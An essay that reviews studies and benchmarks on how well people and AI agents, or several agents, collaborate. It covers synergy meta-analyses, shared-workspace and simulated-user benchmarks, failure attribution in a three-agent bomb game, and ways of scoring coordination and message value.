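Suppose a person answers 70% of a set of questions correctly, an agent answers 80%, and the two together answer 76%. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls this human augmentation, because the pair beats the person working alone. The pair lacks human-AI synergy, which would require it to beat the agent as well. Augmentation is the right measure if the law or common sense requires a person to take part, but otherwise the agent should have worked alone.

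Synergy is hard to achieve because the partners have to be good at judging which of them is right, which is a different skill from answering the questions. If the agent and the person make unrelated mistakes, then out of 100 questions both are right on 56, only the agent on 24, only the person on 14, and neither on 6. A pair that always recognised the right answer when one member had it would score 94%. If the pair keeps the 56 answers that both had right, its score of 76% means that it chose correctly on 20 of the 38 questions where only one member was right. Always siding with the agent would have been correct on 24 of those 38.

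Two people working together make a useful fourth condition. If two people scored 78%, the agent would be a slightly worse partner than a second person, even though it does better alone than a person does. *Pairit* (2026) is a platform that can run human pairs and mixed pairs from one configuration, which makes it easier to keep the instructions and the means of communication the same.

With 300 answers in each condition, the six-point gain and the four-point loss would each be uncertain by about seven points, so either could be due to chance. The real uncertainty is larger because answers from the same participant tend to be similar, so recruiting more people usually helps more than asking each person for more answers.

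### How often a pair beats its better member

Vaccaro and colleagues analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Compared with people alone, the combinations did better by 0.64, a medium to large effect. Compared with whichever member was better alone, they did worse by 0.23:

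| Pair compared with its better member | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better than the AI alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than the person alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, people and AI together should more often do worse than the AI alone as models overtake people at more tasks.

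In October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (2026) updated the results. The gain over people alone was 0.53, and the loss against the better member was 0.35. The intervals for the old and new losses overlap, so the loss has not clearly grown. The gain is based on 1,955 results, but only 171 of those included a test of the AI alone, which is needed to tell whether the person contributed anything.

These experiments provide little evidence about equal partners. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance.

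Most of the experiments also gave people little opportunity to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the same studies and found tentative evidence that results were better when participants were told whether their answers were right. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when participants had this feedback and with losses when they didn't. The studies also differed in other ways, so only an experiment that varies the feedback can show whether it caused these differences.

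Some teams of a person and a model do outperform both members working alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) tested people with GPT-4o and with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. People answered 55.5% of the questions correctly on their own and did better with either model. People with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o scored far higher than Llama when the models worked alone, but the gap was much smaller when each worked with a person, so a solo benchmark can exaggerate how much a user would gain from the stronger model.

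Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a similar advantage in a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only people or only models because people and models made different mistakes. But the study pooled separate diagnoses, which is closer to voting than to working as partners.

### Two people, or a person and a model

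*Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration* (Lin, Tomlin and colleagues, 2023) compared human pairs with human-AI pairs on joint decisions. Its test suite, DialOp, has three tasks, and the partners are equals in only one.

That task is Assignment, in which two conference organisers match eight reviewers to eight papers. A table gives a score for how well each reviewer suits each paper, and each player has a 40% chance of seeing any given score. On average, both players see 16% of the scores, only one sees 48%, and neither sees 36%. The software multiplies each player's scores by a different hidden number, so the players can't just read them out and have to say things like "Alice would be much better than Bob for this paper". Either player can propose a complete matching, which takes effect only if the other accepts.

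Lin and colleagues kept a game only if the best matching based on both players' information was worth at least 1.25 times what either could achieve by guessing the missing scores. A player deciding alone could therefore reach at most 80% of the best result. Human pairs averaged roughly 90%, so their conversations clearly helped.

The other two tasks have unequal roles. In Planning, an assistant with a database of sights proposes an itinerary, and a user with preferences and a budget accepts or rejects it. In Mediation, an assistant finds flights for two users who can't talk to each other. People scored about 90% on Planning and nearly 100% on Mediation. In all, Lin and colleagues collected 409 conversations between people, with a median length of about eight minutes.

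They then had 13 people hold 77 conversations with GPT-3. These conversations were longer than those between people, but the decisions were worse. GPT-3 repeated similar proposals, invented flights, and ignored statements such as "I cannot make any flights on Friday". When it got stuck, the researchers told participants to accept the best proposal they could get. Otherwise, the conversations could have been even longer. Two copies of GPT-3 talking to each other did even worse, which suggests that the people made up for some of its failures.

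GPT-3 is far behind current models, so the size of this gap is weak evidence of how they would perform. The Assignment task is still a good way to test agents as equal partners, because both players have a veto and the evaluator knows the best achievable result.

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) had two people, two models, or one of each talk for 50 turns about the same ten tangrams, abstract figures made of simple shapes. Human pairs in earlier studies had become more efficient as they went along, but the pairs of models kept writing long geometric descriptions. In mixed pairs, the person often proposed a convention that the model didn't adopt. A success rate might not show this, because a pair can identify the right figure even when only one partner tries to adapt.

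### A shared workspace without turns

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) lets a person and an agent work on the same document at the same time. The pair plans a trip, writes the related-work section of a research paper, or analyses tables of data. Either partner can edit the document or send several messages without waiting for a reply. The software notifies the agent whenever something relevant changes, because the agent can't watch the screen as a person does.

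In the study, 99 participants completed 150 sessions with an agent based on GPT-4o. Afterwards, each participant compared the joint result with one that an agent had produced alone from the initial request.

| | Travel plan | Review of earlier work | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint result preferred (%) | 86 | 66 | 74 |
| 95% interval | 76–96 | 53–79 | 62–86 |
| Satisfaction with the collaboration (1–5) | 3.78 | 3.06 | 4.06 |
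| Balance of initiative (0–1) | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Person's actions spent working directly on the task (%) | 24 | 32 | 21 |

The people who had asked for the results usually preferred the joint ones. But they had helped to make those results, and may have preferred them for that reason. The agent working alone also never learned the preferences that participants mentioned during the joint work. Giving it those preferences at the start would show how much of the advantage came from the information and how much from working together. The comparison can't show whether the participants would have done just as well without the agent.

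Every session with a person produced a finished result, but when a language model played the person, the same agent finished only 74% of its travel plans within the 30-step limit. Shao and colleagues attribute the 100% completion rate to the human participants, who made sure that the task got done.

In these simulated sessions, the finished travel plans scored 0.667, compared with 0.591 for GPT-4o working alone. But GPT-4o finished a larger share of its plans alone (87%), so if unfinished plans count as zero, working alone scores slightly higher, at 0.52 against 0.49. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the simulated collaboration still scores higher by this measure, at 0.64 against 0.57.

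In Collaborative Gym, the person and the agent can each change the document without the other's permission. They aren't equals in other respects, because the person sets the task and judges the result, and the agent's instructions describe it as a helpful agent.

To test whether free timing matters, Shao and colleagues had professional travel planners and data analysts also use a version with strict turns. Satisfaction was higher without turns, at 3.95 against 3.55 for travel and 4.25 against 3.55 for data analysis. For each task, 14 of the 20 comparisons (70%) favoured the version without turns, which by itself could be due to chance.

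### Effort, initiative and control

The balance of initiative in the table is an entropy. A language model marks each message that directs the work or establishes a shared understanding. If *p* is the person's share of those messages, the balance is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Initiative entropy is 1 when both partners take the initiative equally often and 0 when one partner always does. A 70 to 30 split gives 0.88 whichever partner has the larger share, so an evaluator should also report who led.

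People don't necessarily want to share the initiative evenly with an agent. Participants shared it more evenly in travel planning than in data analysis, but they were more satisfied with data analysis. There, the agent did most of the coding and the person mainly asked new questions. The least popular task was reviewing earlier work. Participants often knew the field and had firm views on how to organise the papers, so they gave the agent step-by-step instructions.

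They also did the largest share of direct work on that task. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that people value being able to step in. It could equally mean that people had to repair the agent's writing. Recording how often people undo or rewrite the agent's work would help distinguish control they want from effort they would rather avoid.

In principle, an evaluator could combine these measures into one number. Lin and colleagues define the goal of a conversation as the value of the decision minus a penalty for each message. In their results, though, they report decision quality and conversation length separately, which is sensible because there is no agreed way to weigh a minute of the user's time against a better decision.

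### Simulated partners

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so many benchmarks have a language model play the person. In τ-bench, the simulated customer can only talk. *τ²-bench*, its 2025 successor by Barres, Dong and colleagues, adds telephone support tasks in which the customer must also act. The agent can look up an account and enable roaming, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode. A program then checks whether the simulated phone works.

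Barres and colleagues also tested the agent alone, giving it a written description of the problem and control of the phone. Having to guide a customer instead lowered the success rate by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1, to 34%, and by 25 points for o4-mini. The best models have since closed this gap. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* lists a top score of 99.1%.

The roles in τ²-bench are unequal by design. The agent works out what is wrong, and the customer only has to follow instructions. The roles are unequal in a different way in *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering*, by Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme, where the agent is a coordinator that gathers information from simulated organisations of 2 to 20 people on behalf of one user.

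*CollabBench* (2026) comes closer to equality. In one of its games, two partners search a house for objects and bring them to the right place. In the other, they cook together in Overcooked. Both can act and send messages, and neither can command the other. The simulated partner has one of 15 profiles for each game or kitchen layout. To create these profiles, the researchers gave several language models different levels of the Big Five personality traits, such as openness, and had them play. They then grouped similar behaviour into profiles and kept those that the models followed most consistently.

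Varied partners made the games harder. Compared with uniform partners, the household task took 9.3% more steps and the Overcooked score fell by 23.1%.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to finish quickly and to treat its partner well. In the household game, its average fell from 84.5 steps to 71.6 when it played as the first agent, close to GPT-5.2's 67.5. When they rewarded only speed, the model also became faster but gradually stopped communicating, as if it were playing alone. Fifteen people tried the untrained model and both trained versions. Both trained versions needed fewer steps than the untrained one, but participants described the version trained only for speed as efficient but cold, a drawback that step counts alone would not have revealed.

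The scores for how the agent treats its partner have two weaknesses. The trustfulness score partly measures whether the agent reliably carries out the player's instructions, which is a standard for a helper, not an equal. Also, DeepSeek-V3.1 both played the partners and judged how well the agent had treated them, and its scores may favor a style that people would find tiresome.

### Do simulated people behave like real ones?

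A simulated user can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a person. In τ²-bench, annotators found mistakes by the simulated customer in 16% of telephone support conversations, compared with 40% in the older retail tasks. The simulated customer followed its script better, but the annotators' check did not test whether real customers would behave the same way. For CollabBench, scores with partners played by two different models correlated well (r = 0.82), which shows only that the two simulations give similar results.

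Shao and colleagues compared their simulated sessions with real ones. The same kinds of agent failure were common in both, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Annotators shown a pair of transcripts picked out the simulated user only 57% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance. However, the simulated users finished fewer tasks than the real ones.

The most direct test is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026). They replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 people and compared the results with those from 31 simulated users on the same 165 tasks. The agent, based on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as customers, reaching 77.8% with the easiest one.

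The simulated customers were too helpful. They gave complete details at the start, whereas a real customer might say only that they needed help with a return. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. On a combined index of similarity to people, the best simulation scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. A prompt that described how real customers behave made one model more realistic in some ways but lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6.

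Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the choice of simulated user alone can change an agent's score. The same agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. They then selected 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, so that the agent averaged 50% with simulated users. With people in the United States, it averaged 45.2%.

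The averages are close, but success rates on some tasks differed widely between simulated users and people. On the tasks where the agent had failed all five times with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Some of that difference may be luck, since an agent with a 20% chance of success on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation for the tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time in simulation but only 39.0% of the time with people.

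Success also differed between groups of people, which a benchmark with one simulated user can't detect. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 or over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second rate comes from only 22 people.

People's judgments of success also differed from the benchmark's. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. Ratings of efficiency and other qualities were nearly the same for conversations that the checker passed and failed. Both kinds of judgment are needed, because a customer may not notice that the agent changed the wrong order, and the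 checker doesn't measure whether the conversation was exhausting.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people. The evaluator should report whether the agents still rank in the same order. The smaller set needs its own design for equal partners, because the evidence from τ-bench concerns customers and assistants. Simulated users who agree too readily make the agent's job easier, and when they are meant to be equal partners, they also give up their veto.

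## Finding out why a team failed

A success rate shows how often a team failed but not why. To find out, the evaluator has to read a record of the episode that shows separately what each agent observed, noted privately, sent, received and did. A combined transcript can mislead, because a message that looks clear to someone who sees everything may have meant nothing to its recipient.

It helps to trace a piece of information through the team, checking in order whether the agent that had it sent it to the agent that needed it, whether the recipient understood it as the sender meant it, whether the recipient used it, and whether the resulting action was still right when it took effect. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* similarly distinguishes sending enough information, selecting the relevant evidence and using what arrives. The HiddenBench groups mostly failed to share their facts, while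 the maze partners who numbered cells differently shared theirs but misunderstood each other.

### Three agents and a bomb

In Sanzaru, which Li and colleagues adapted from the party game *BOMBANANA!*, three copies of a model have to cut the right wire on a bomb. Deaf sees the bomb and can speak and gesture, but can't hear. Mute has the manual and can hear and gesture, but can't speak. Blind has the cutters and can speak, but can't see. Deaf therefore has to describe the bomb aloud so that Mute can look up the wire and signal it to Deaf, who then tells Blind which wire to cut.

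The gestures come from a set of 42 hand symbols with no fixed meaning, so the team has to agree on a code. The team loses if it takes a wrong action or runs out of rounds, and the agents don't know how many rounds they have. As in GPTNT, only one agent can act, so the agents are not quite equal partners.

One episode, played by three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, shows how the four questions work. The manual's three rules were to cut the blue wire for a blue light, the yellow wire for a green light, and the green wire for a red light.

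Mute shared the information by sending the whole manual in one turn, using 21 gestures. It numbered the colours from 1 to 4 and turned each rule into a pair of counts: 4 and 4, 2 and 3, 1 and 2. Deaf could see the light and the wires, so it now had everything it needed to name the right wire.

*Was it understood?* No. Mute had explained its numbering only in its private notes. Deaf took the counts for positions in a five-by-five grid of letters, where 4,4 is T and 2,3 is H, and reported that the message spelled "THE". (In the standard grid, the last pair is actually B.)

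*Was it used?* Deaf did respond to what it thought Mute had said, by spending the remaining rounds asking for more letters.

*Was the timing right?* The team ran out of rounds, but more rounds would have helped only if the agents had noticed their misunderstanding.

To find the decisive failure, Li and colleagues ask whether the team would have won if one thing had gone right and nothing else had changed. Here, an agreed numbering would probably have been enough. This is not certain, because the bomb also carried a sign forbidding the cut that the manual required, and teams given misleading instructions of this kind were unusually likely to hesitate. Even a careful diagnosis therefore involves guessing what would have happened.

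Another team ran out of rounds for a different reason. Deaf described the bomb to Blind in the first round but never to Mute, who learned the colour of the light only in the eighth and final round. An evaluator who recorded only how the episodes ended would have put the two failures in the same category.

### The 771 lost episodes

Seven models played 1,512 episodes of Sanzaru and won 49% of them. Gemini 3.8 Flash won 86% and Qwen-3.8-Flash won 20%. A single GPT-5.6 Luna agent with the manual, the cutters and a full view of the bomb solved 90% of the puzzles, while a team of three copies of the model solved 41%. Part of this gap arises because the team had to communicate by hand symbols, which few real teams do.

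The gap also disappeared on one kind of puzzle, in which a light flashes several times and the agents have to count the flashes of one colour. The team and the single agent each solved 44% of the standard versions. The agents could see only the last three rounds of their history, and the single agent lost whenever it failed to keep a running count, so better communication alone would not have been enough.

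Li and colleagues attributed about 60% of the losses to communication failures. Some teams never agreed on a code, misread the one they had, or gave information to the wrong teammate. Others had a code that worked but was too slow. One team used only "yes" and "no", needed three or four rounds for each wire, and ran out of time. About 25% of the losses were reasoning failures, in which Mute named the wrong wire or the answer was out of date by the time Blind cut. In the remaining 14%, an agent usually had the right instruction but kept asking for confirmation. Less often, it acted before there was an answer.

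Communication failures accounted for about 75% of lost episodes for Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen-3.8-Flash, but 30% for Gemini, whose teams more often communicated well and then chose the wrong wire. Gemini's teams lost only 30 episodes, so its percentages are rough.

Qwen-3.8-Flash won far more episodes when it could reason freely: 20.4% with reasoning turned off, 30.6% with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, and 59.7% with no separate limit. The 4,096-token limit helped more teams to act, but they made slightly more wrong moves. Without the limit, wrong moves fell from 109 to 27. Three of the seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5, had reasoning turned off in the main test, so the ranking partly reflects that setting. Some of their communication failures may also have come from too little thought about what a teammate could perceive.

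When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Luna's teams exactly which routes to use and who should invent the code, their success rate fell from 41% to 21%. The teams made fewer wrong moves but ran out of time twice as often.

### How far to trust a failure label

Three copies of Claude Opus 5 independently assigned a cause to every lost episode in Sanzaru. Pairs of them agreed 86% of the time, with a kappa of 0.83. Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. All three copies chose the same cause in 616 of the 771 episodes. In another 141, only two agreed, and a fourth copy, acting as judge, overruled them in 34 of these.

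This shows that the model applies the categories consistently, but not that its labels are correct, because copies of one model can make the same mistake. A person checked 157 of the disputed episodes and none of the undisputed ones. The instructions also set some labels in advance. For bombs with a changing light, the coders had to label a late cut as a timing failure unless they found an earlier failure that explained the loss.

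To judge whether a behaviour contributes to failure, an evaluator also has to look for it in successful episodes. Agents acted on a guess about what a symbol meant in 74% of the losses, but Li and colleagues did not label the wins for this behaviour, so it may have been common there too. They report figures for both wins and losses only for messages that the recipient could not perceive, such as speech to Deaf. These occurred in 19% of losses and 11% of wins.

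Other studies suggest that judges agree much more on whether something failed than on why. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), a study of single models, raters agreed closely on whether an answer was right (kappa 0.85 to 0.93), but independent raters did not reproduce the labels for the cause of an error. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that models reading whole debates could sometimes recognise broad kinds of failure but struggled to trace an error to a particular turn or tell whether a later reply had repaired it.

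High raw agreement can hide unreliable labels. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), two model judges agreed 80% of the time on whether wrong reasoning had caused a decision, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.17. This kappa implies that the judges would have agreed about 76% of the time if they had assigned the label at random but at the same rates.

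According to *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a failed run may have no single cause, because correcting any one of several steps would have saved it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) narrows the choice by defining the failing step as the earliest one after which every possible continuation fails. Nobody can try every continuation, but an evaluator can correct one message and rerun the episode several times from a saved point. If the team then usually succeeds, the diagnosis has much better support than a label alone would provide.

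### Scoring coordination separately from success

A program can also score agents' coordination without assigning a cause to each failure. *CoCoBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this for 897 tasks in simulated homes. Each task tests one of four things: dividing the work, doing steps in the right order, sharing a tool, or handing objects over at an agreed place.

For a shared tool, the score is:

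(1 − c / a) × min(1, M / L)

where a is the number of attempts to use the tool, c is the number of attempts that collided with another agent's, M is the number of steps in a reference plan and L is the number the team took. Suppose two agents have to slice a potato and an apple with one knife. They make four attempts to take the knife, one of them while the other agent is holding it, and use 15 steps where the reference plan has 12. They score (1 − 1/4) × 12/15 = 0.6, whether or not they finish the slicing.

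The success rates show how much an overall average can hide:

| Model | All tasks (%) | Dividing work (%) | Order (%) | Shared tool (%) | Handoffs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.8 | 57.3 | 90.2 | 96.5 | 94.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5 | 38.1 | 94.7 | 93.9 | 85.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.1 | 89.4 | 47.1 | 75.7 | 40.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 57.6 | 71.6 | 3.6 | 93.5 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 24.6 | 95.0 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

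The two models with the best overall results did worse than the others at dividing work, while the weakest model in the table did best at it.

A team can score well on coordination and still fail its tasks. Cosmos3-Nano-16B had an average coordination score of 0.86 on the shared-tool tasks but completed only 1.7% of them. The score's formula helps to explain this, because a team that stops early has few chances to collide and avoids the penalty for taking too long. Conversely, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 63.1% of all tasks, but its plans followed the rules in only 47.2% of episodes, so at least a quarter of its successes involved breaking a rule.

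The average success rate of 11 models fell from 48.8% with two agents to 45.8% with three and 43.1% with four. This is weak evidence about the effect of partners, because in these runs a single planner saw what every agent saw and chose all their actions. The decline shows either that planning for more agents is somewhat harder or that the tasks for larger teams were harder.

Chen and colleagues tested separate agents on 240 of the tasks with four models. The central planner succeeded 48.0% of the time, separate agents that could send messages 39.6%, and separate agents without messages 36.7%. Messages therefore closed only about a quarter of the gap between separate agents and the central planner.

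### Which actions contributed

Coordination scores like these describe the team as a whole. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures what each agent contributed by comparing its actions with reference sequences that lead to a finished dish. In the game, two cooks have different equipment and can exchange ingredients only over a counter, and only one knows the recipe. An agent's progress score is roughly twice the number of its actions that match the reference in the right order, divided by the combined length of the two sequences. An agent that completes all 8 reference actions in order, but takes 12 actions in total, scores about 0.8.

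Sun and colleagues also score requests and responses separately. A request counts as good if carrying it out would bring the partner closer to completing its part of the recipe. Most of the larger models were better at responding than at making requests, and good responses depended on good requests. GPT-4o completed 94% of the easiest tasks and 4% of the hardest, while people did almost perfectly at every level.

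The models are old, but an evaluator can still use the method to find out which side of an exchange is failing. Someone has to list every good sequence of actions, which is possible for a recipe, but in a more open task the score would penalise a good plan that nobody had listed.

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from success instead of using reference sequences. Its 100 main tasks take place in an online role-playing game, with 3 to 20 agents that have different skills. A language model first picks out the actions that completed the task. It then goes back one round at a time and marks every action that helped make a later useful action possible. The score is the share of all actions that it marked.

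In one task, a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard have to make a magic staff from a bead and five sticks, which are made from the lumberjack's logs. In one successful episode, 12 of the 27 actions contributed, which gives a score of 44%.

The average score counts every failed task as zero, so it combines how often an agent succeeds with what share of its actions contribute when it does. Gemini 3 Flash had the best average, 0.32, which is the product of its success rate (52%) and the share of its actions that contributed in successful tasks (about 61%). Shu and colleagues' conclusion that the vast majority of agents' actions do not contribute to success is therefore misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed fewer tasks (45%), but a slightly larger share of its actions contributed when it succeeded (65%). Evaluators should report the success rate and the score on successful tasks separately.

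The score still depends on a model's judgment of which actions helped. A person agreed with the judge on 69 of 84 actions (kappa 0.64), about as closely as two judge models agreed with each other. Three judge models also ranked the agents in the same order, but this is limited evidence that their judgments are reliable, because the order depends largely on success rates, which the judges don't affect.

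### Do more messages help?

In AgentWorld, GPT-5 Mini sent 44 messages per task and completed 36% of the tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash sent 11 and completed 52%. But DeepSeek R1-70B sent the fewest, between seven and eight, and completed only 20%. This comparison can't show how the messages affected completion rates, because the models differ in many other respects.

Switching messages off is a better test. Without them, Gemini's success rate fell to 22.9%, so communication mattered. Shu and colleagues also examined 61 faulty messages from Gemini. The largest group, 23 messages, were redundant or out of date, such as a question about sticks for a staff that the wizard had already made.

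In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), messages left the scores of two models' teams unchanged and lowered those of GPT-5.6 Luna's teams by 4.4 to 7.1 points. The teams had a lead that already received each worker's results, and most messages were status reports to that lead. However, *CollabSim* (2026) found that a narrower communication channel generally reduced cooperation, because agents did not reliably save the limited space for the most important exchanges.

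### The value of a message in bits

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, value a message by how much it should help its listeners find the right answer, whereas a count of messages gives a greeting the same weight as a vital fact. Their training method, CoSIR, uses a simple task in which two to four agents choose the best of four options. Each option is rated poor, average or good on five attributes, and each agent sees only some of the ratings.

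A program works out how likely each option is to be the best, given the ratings that a listener has. If a message raises the probability of the right option from p to q, its value to that listener is log₂(q / p) bits. Suppose it raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners:

log₂(0.5 / 0.25) + log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 + 1 = 2 bits

If one of them already knew the rating, the message is worth one bit. Repeating it to both is worth nothing. A question is worth as much as a truthful answer to it would be.

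Some true statements have a negative value. For example, a poor rating for the best option makes that option look worse until the other ratings are known. Chen and colleagues don't penalise agents for sharing such facts, and they don't reward an invented rating that happens to support the right choice.

They trained three small models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, with these rewards and another for using the available ratings correctly. On seven collaboration tests that the models had not trained on, scores rose by an average of 3.5 to 4.6 points. When the same training rewarded only the team's final result, they rose by 0.2 to 1.6 points. The feedback on individual messages and answers therefore seems to account for most of the improvement.

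After training, Qwen3-8B scored 75% on HiddenBench, up from 64%, and its agents shared 74% of their private facts, up from 69%. In one task, four agents had to choose a warehouse for relief supplies. Before training, two of them never mentioned their private facts, and all four chose Bayview Warehouse, including the agent that had been told half the warehouse's roof was gone. That agent failed to use its own information, and more sharing by the others might not have fixed this. After training, the two missing facts appeared in the first round, and all four agents chose the right warehouse.

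Sharing the evidence behind a conclusion also lets partners correct it. In another test, a trained agent reported that a word was not in its list, but then wrote out the list. A partner found the word there twice and corrected the team's total.

When GPT-5 mini labelled failures in conversations from three of the tests, the share in which agents ignored their partners' input fell from 26.3% to 22.8% after training. The share with "information withholding" barely changed, from 18.5% to 18.7%, even though agents were sharing more of their private facts on HiddenBench. The sharing measure checks whether the words of a particular fact appear in its holder's messages, while the label is a judgment about a whole conversation. An evaluator using only the label would have missed the improvement in sharing.

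The value in bits is also limited, because it holds only if the listener understands the message and draws the right conclusion. A partner who knew the numbering would have learned from Mute's 21 gestures which wire to cut, but Deaf didn't know the numbering and learned nothing.
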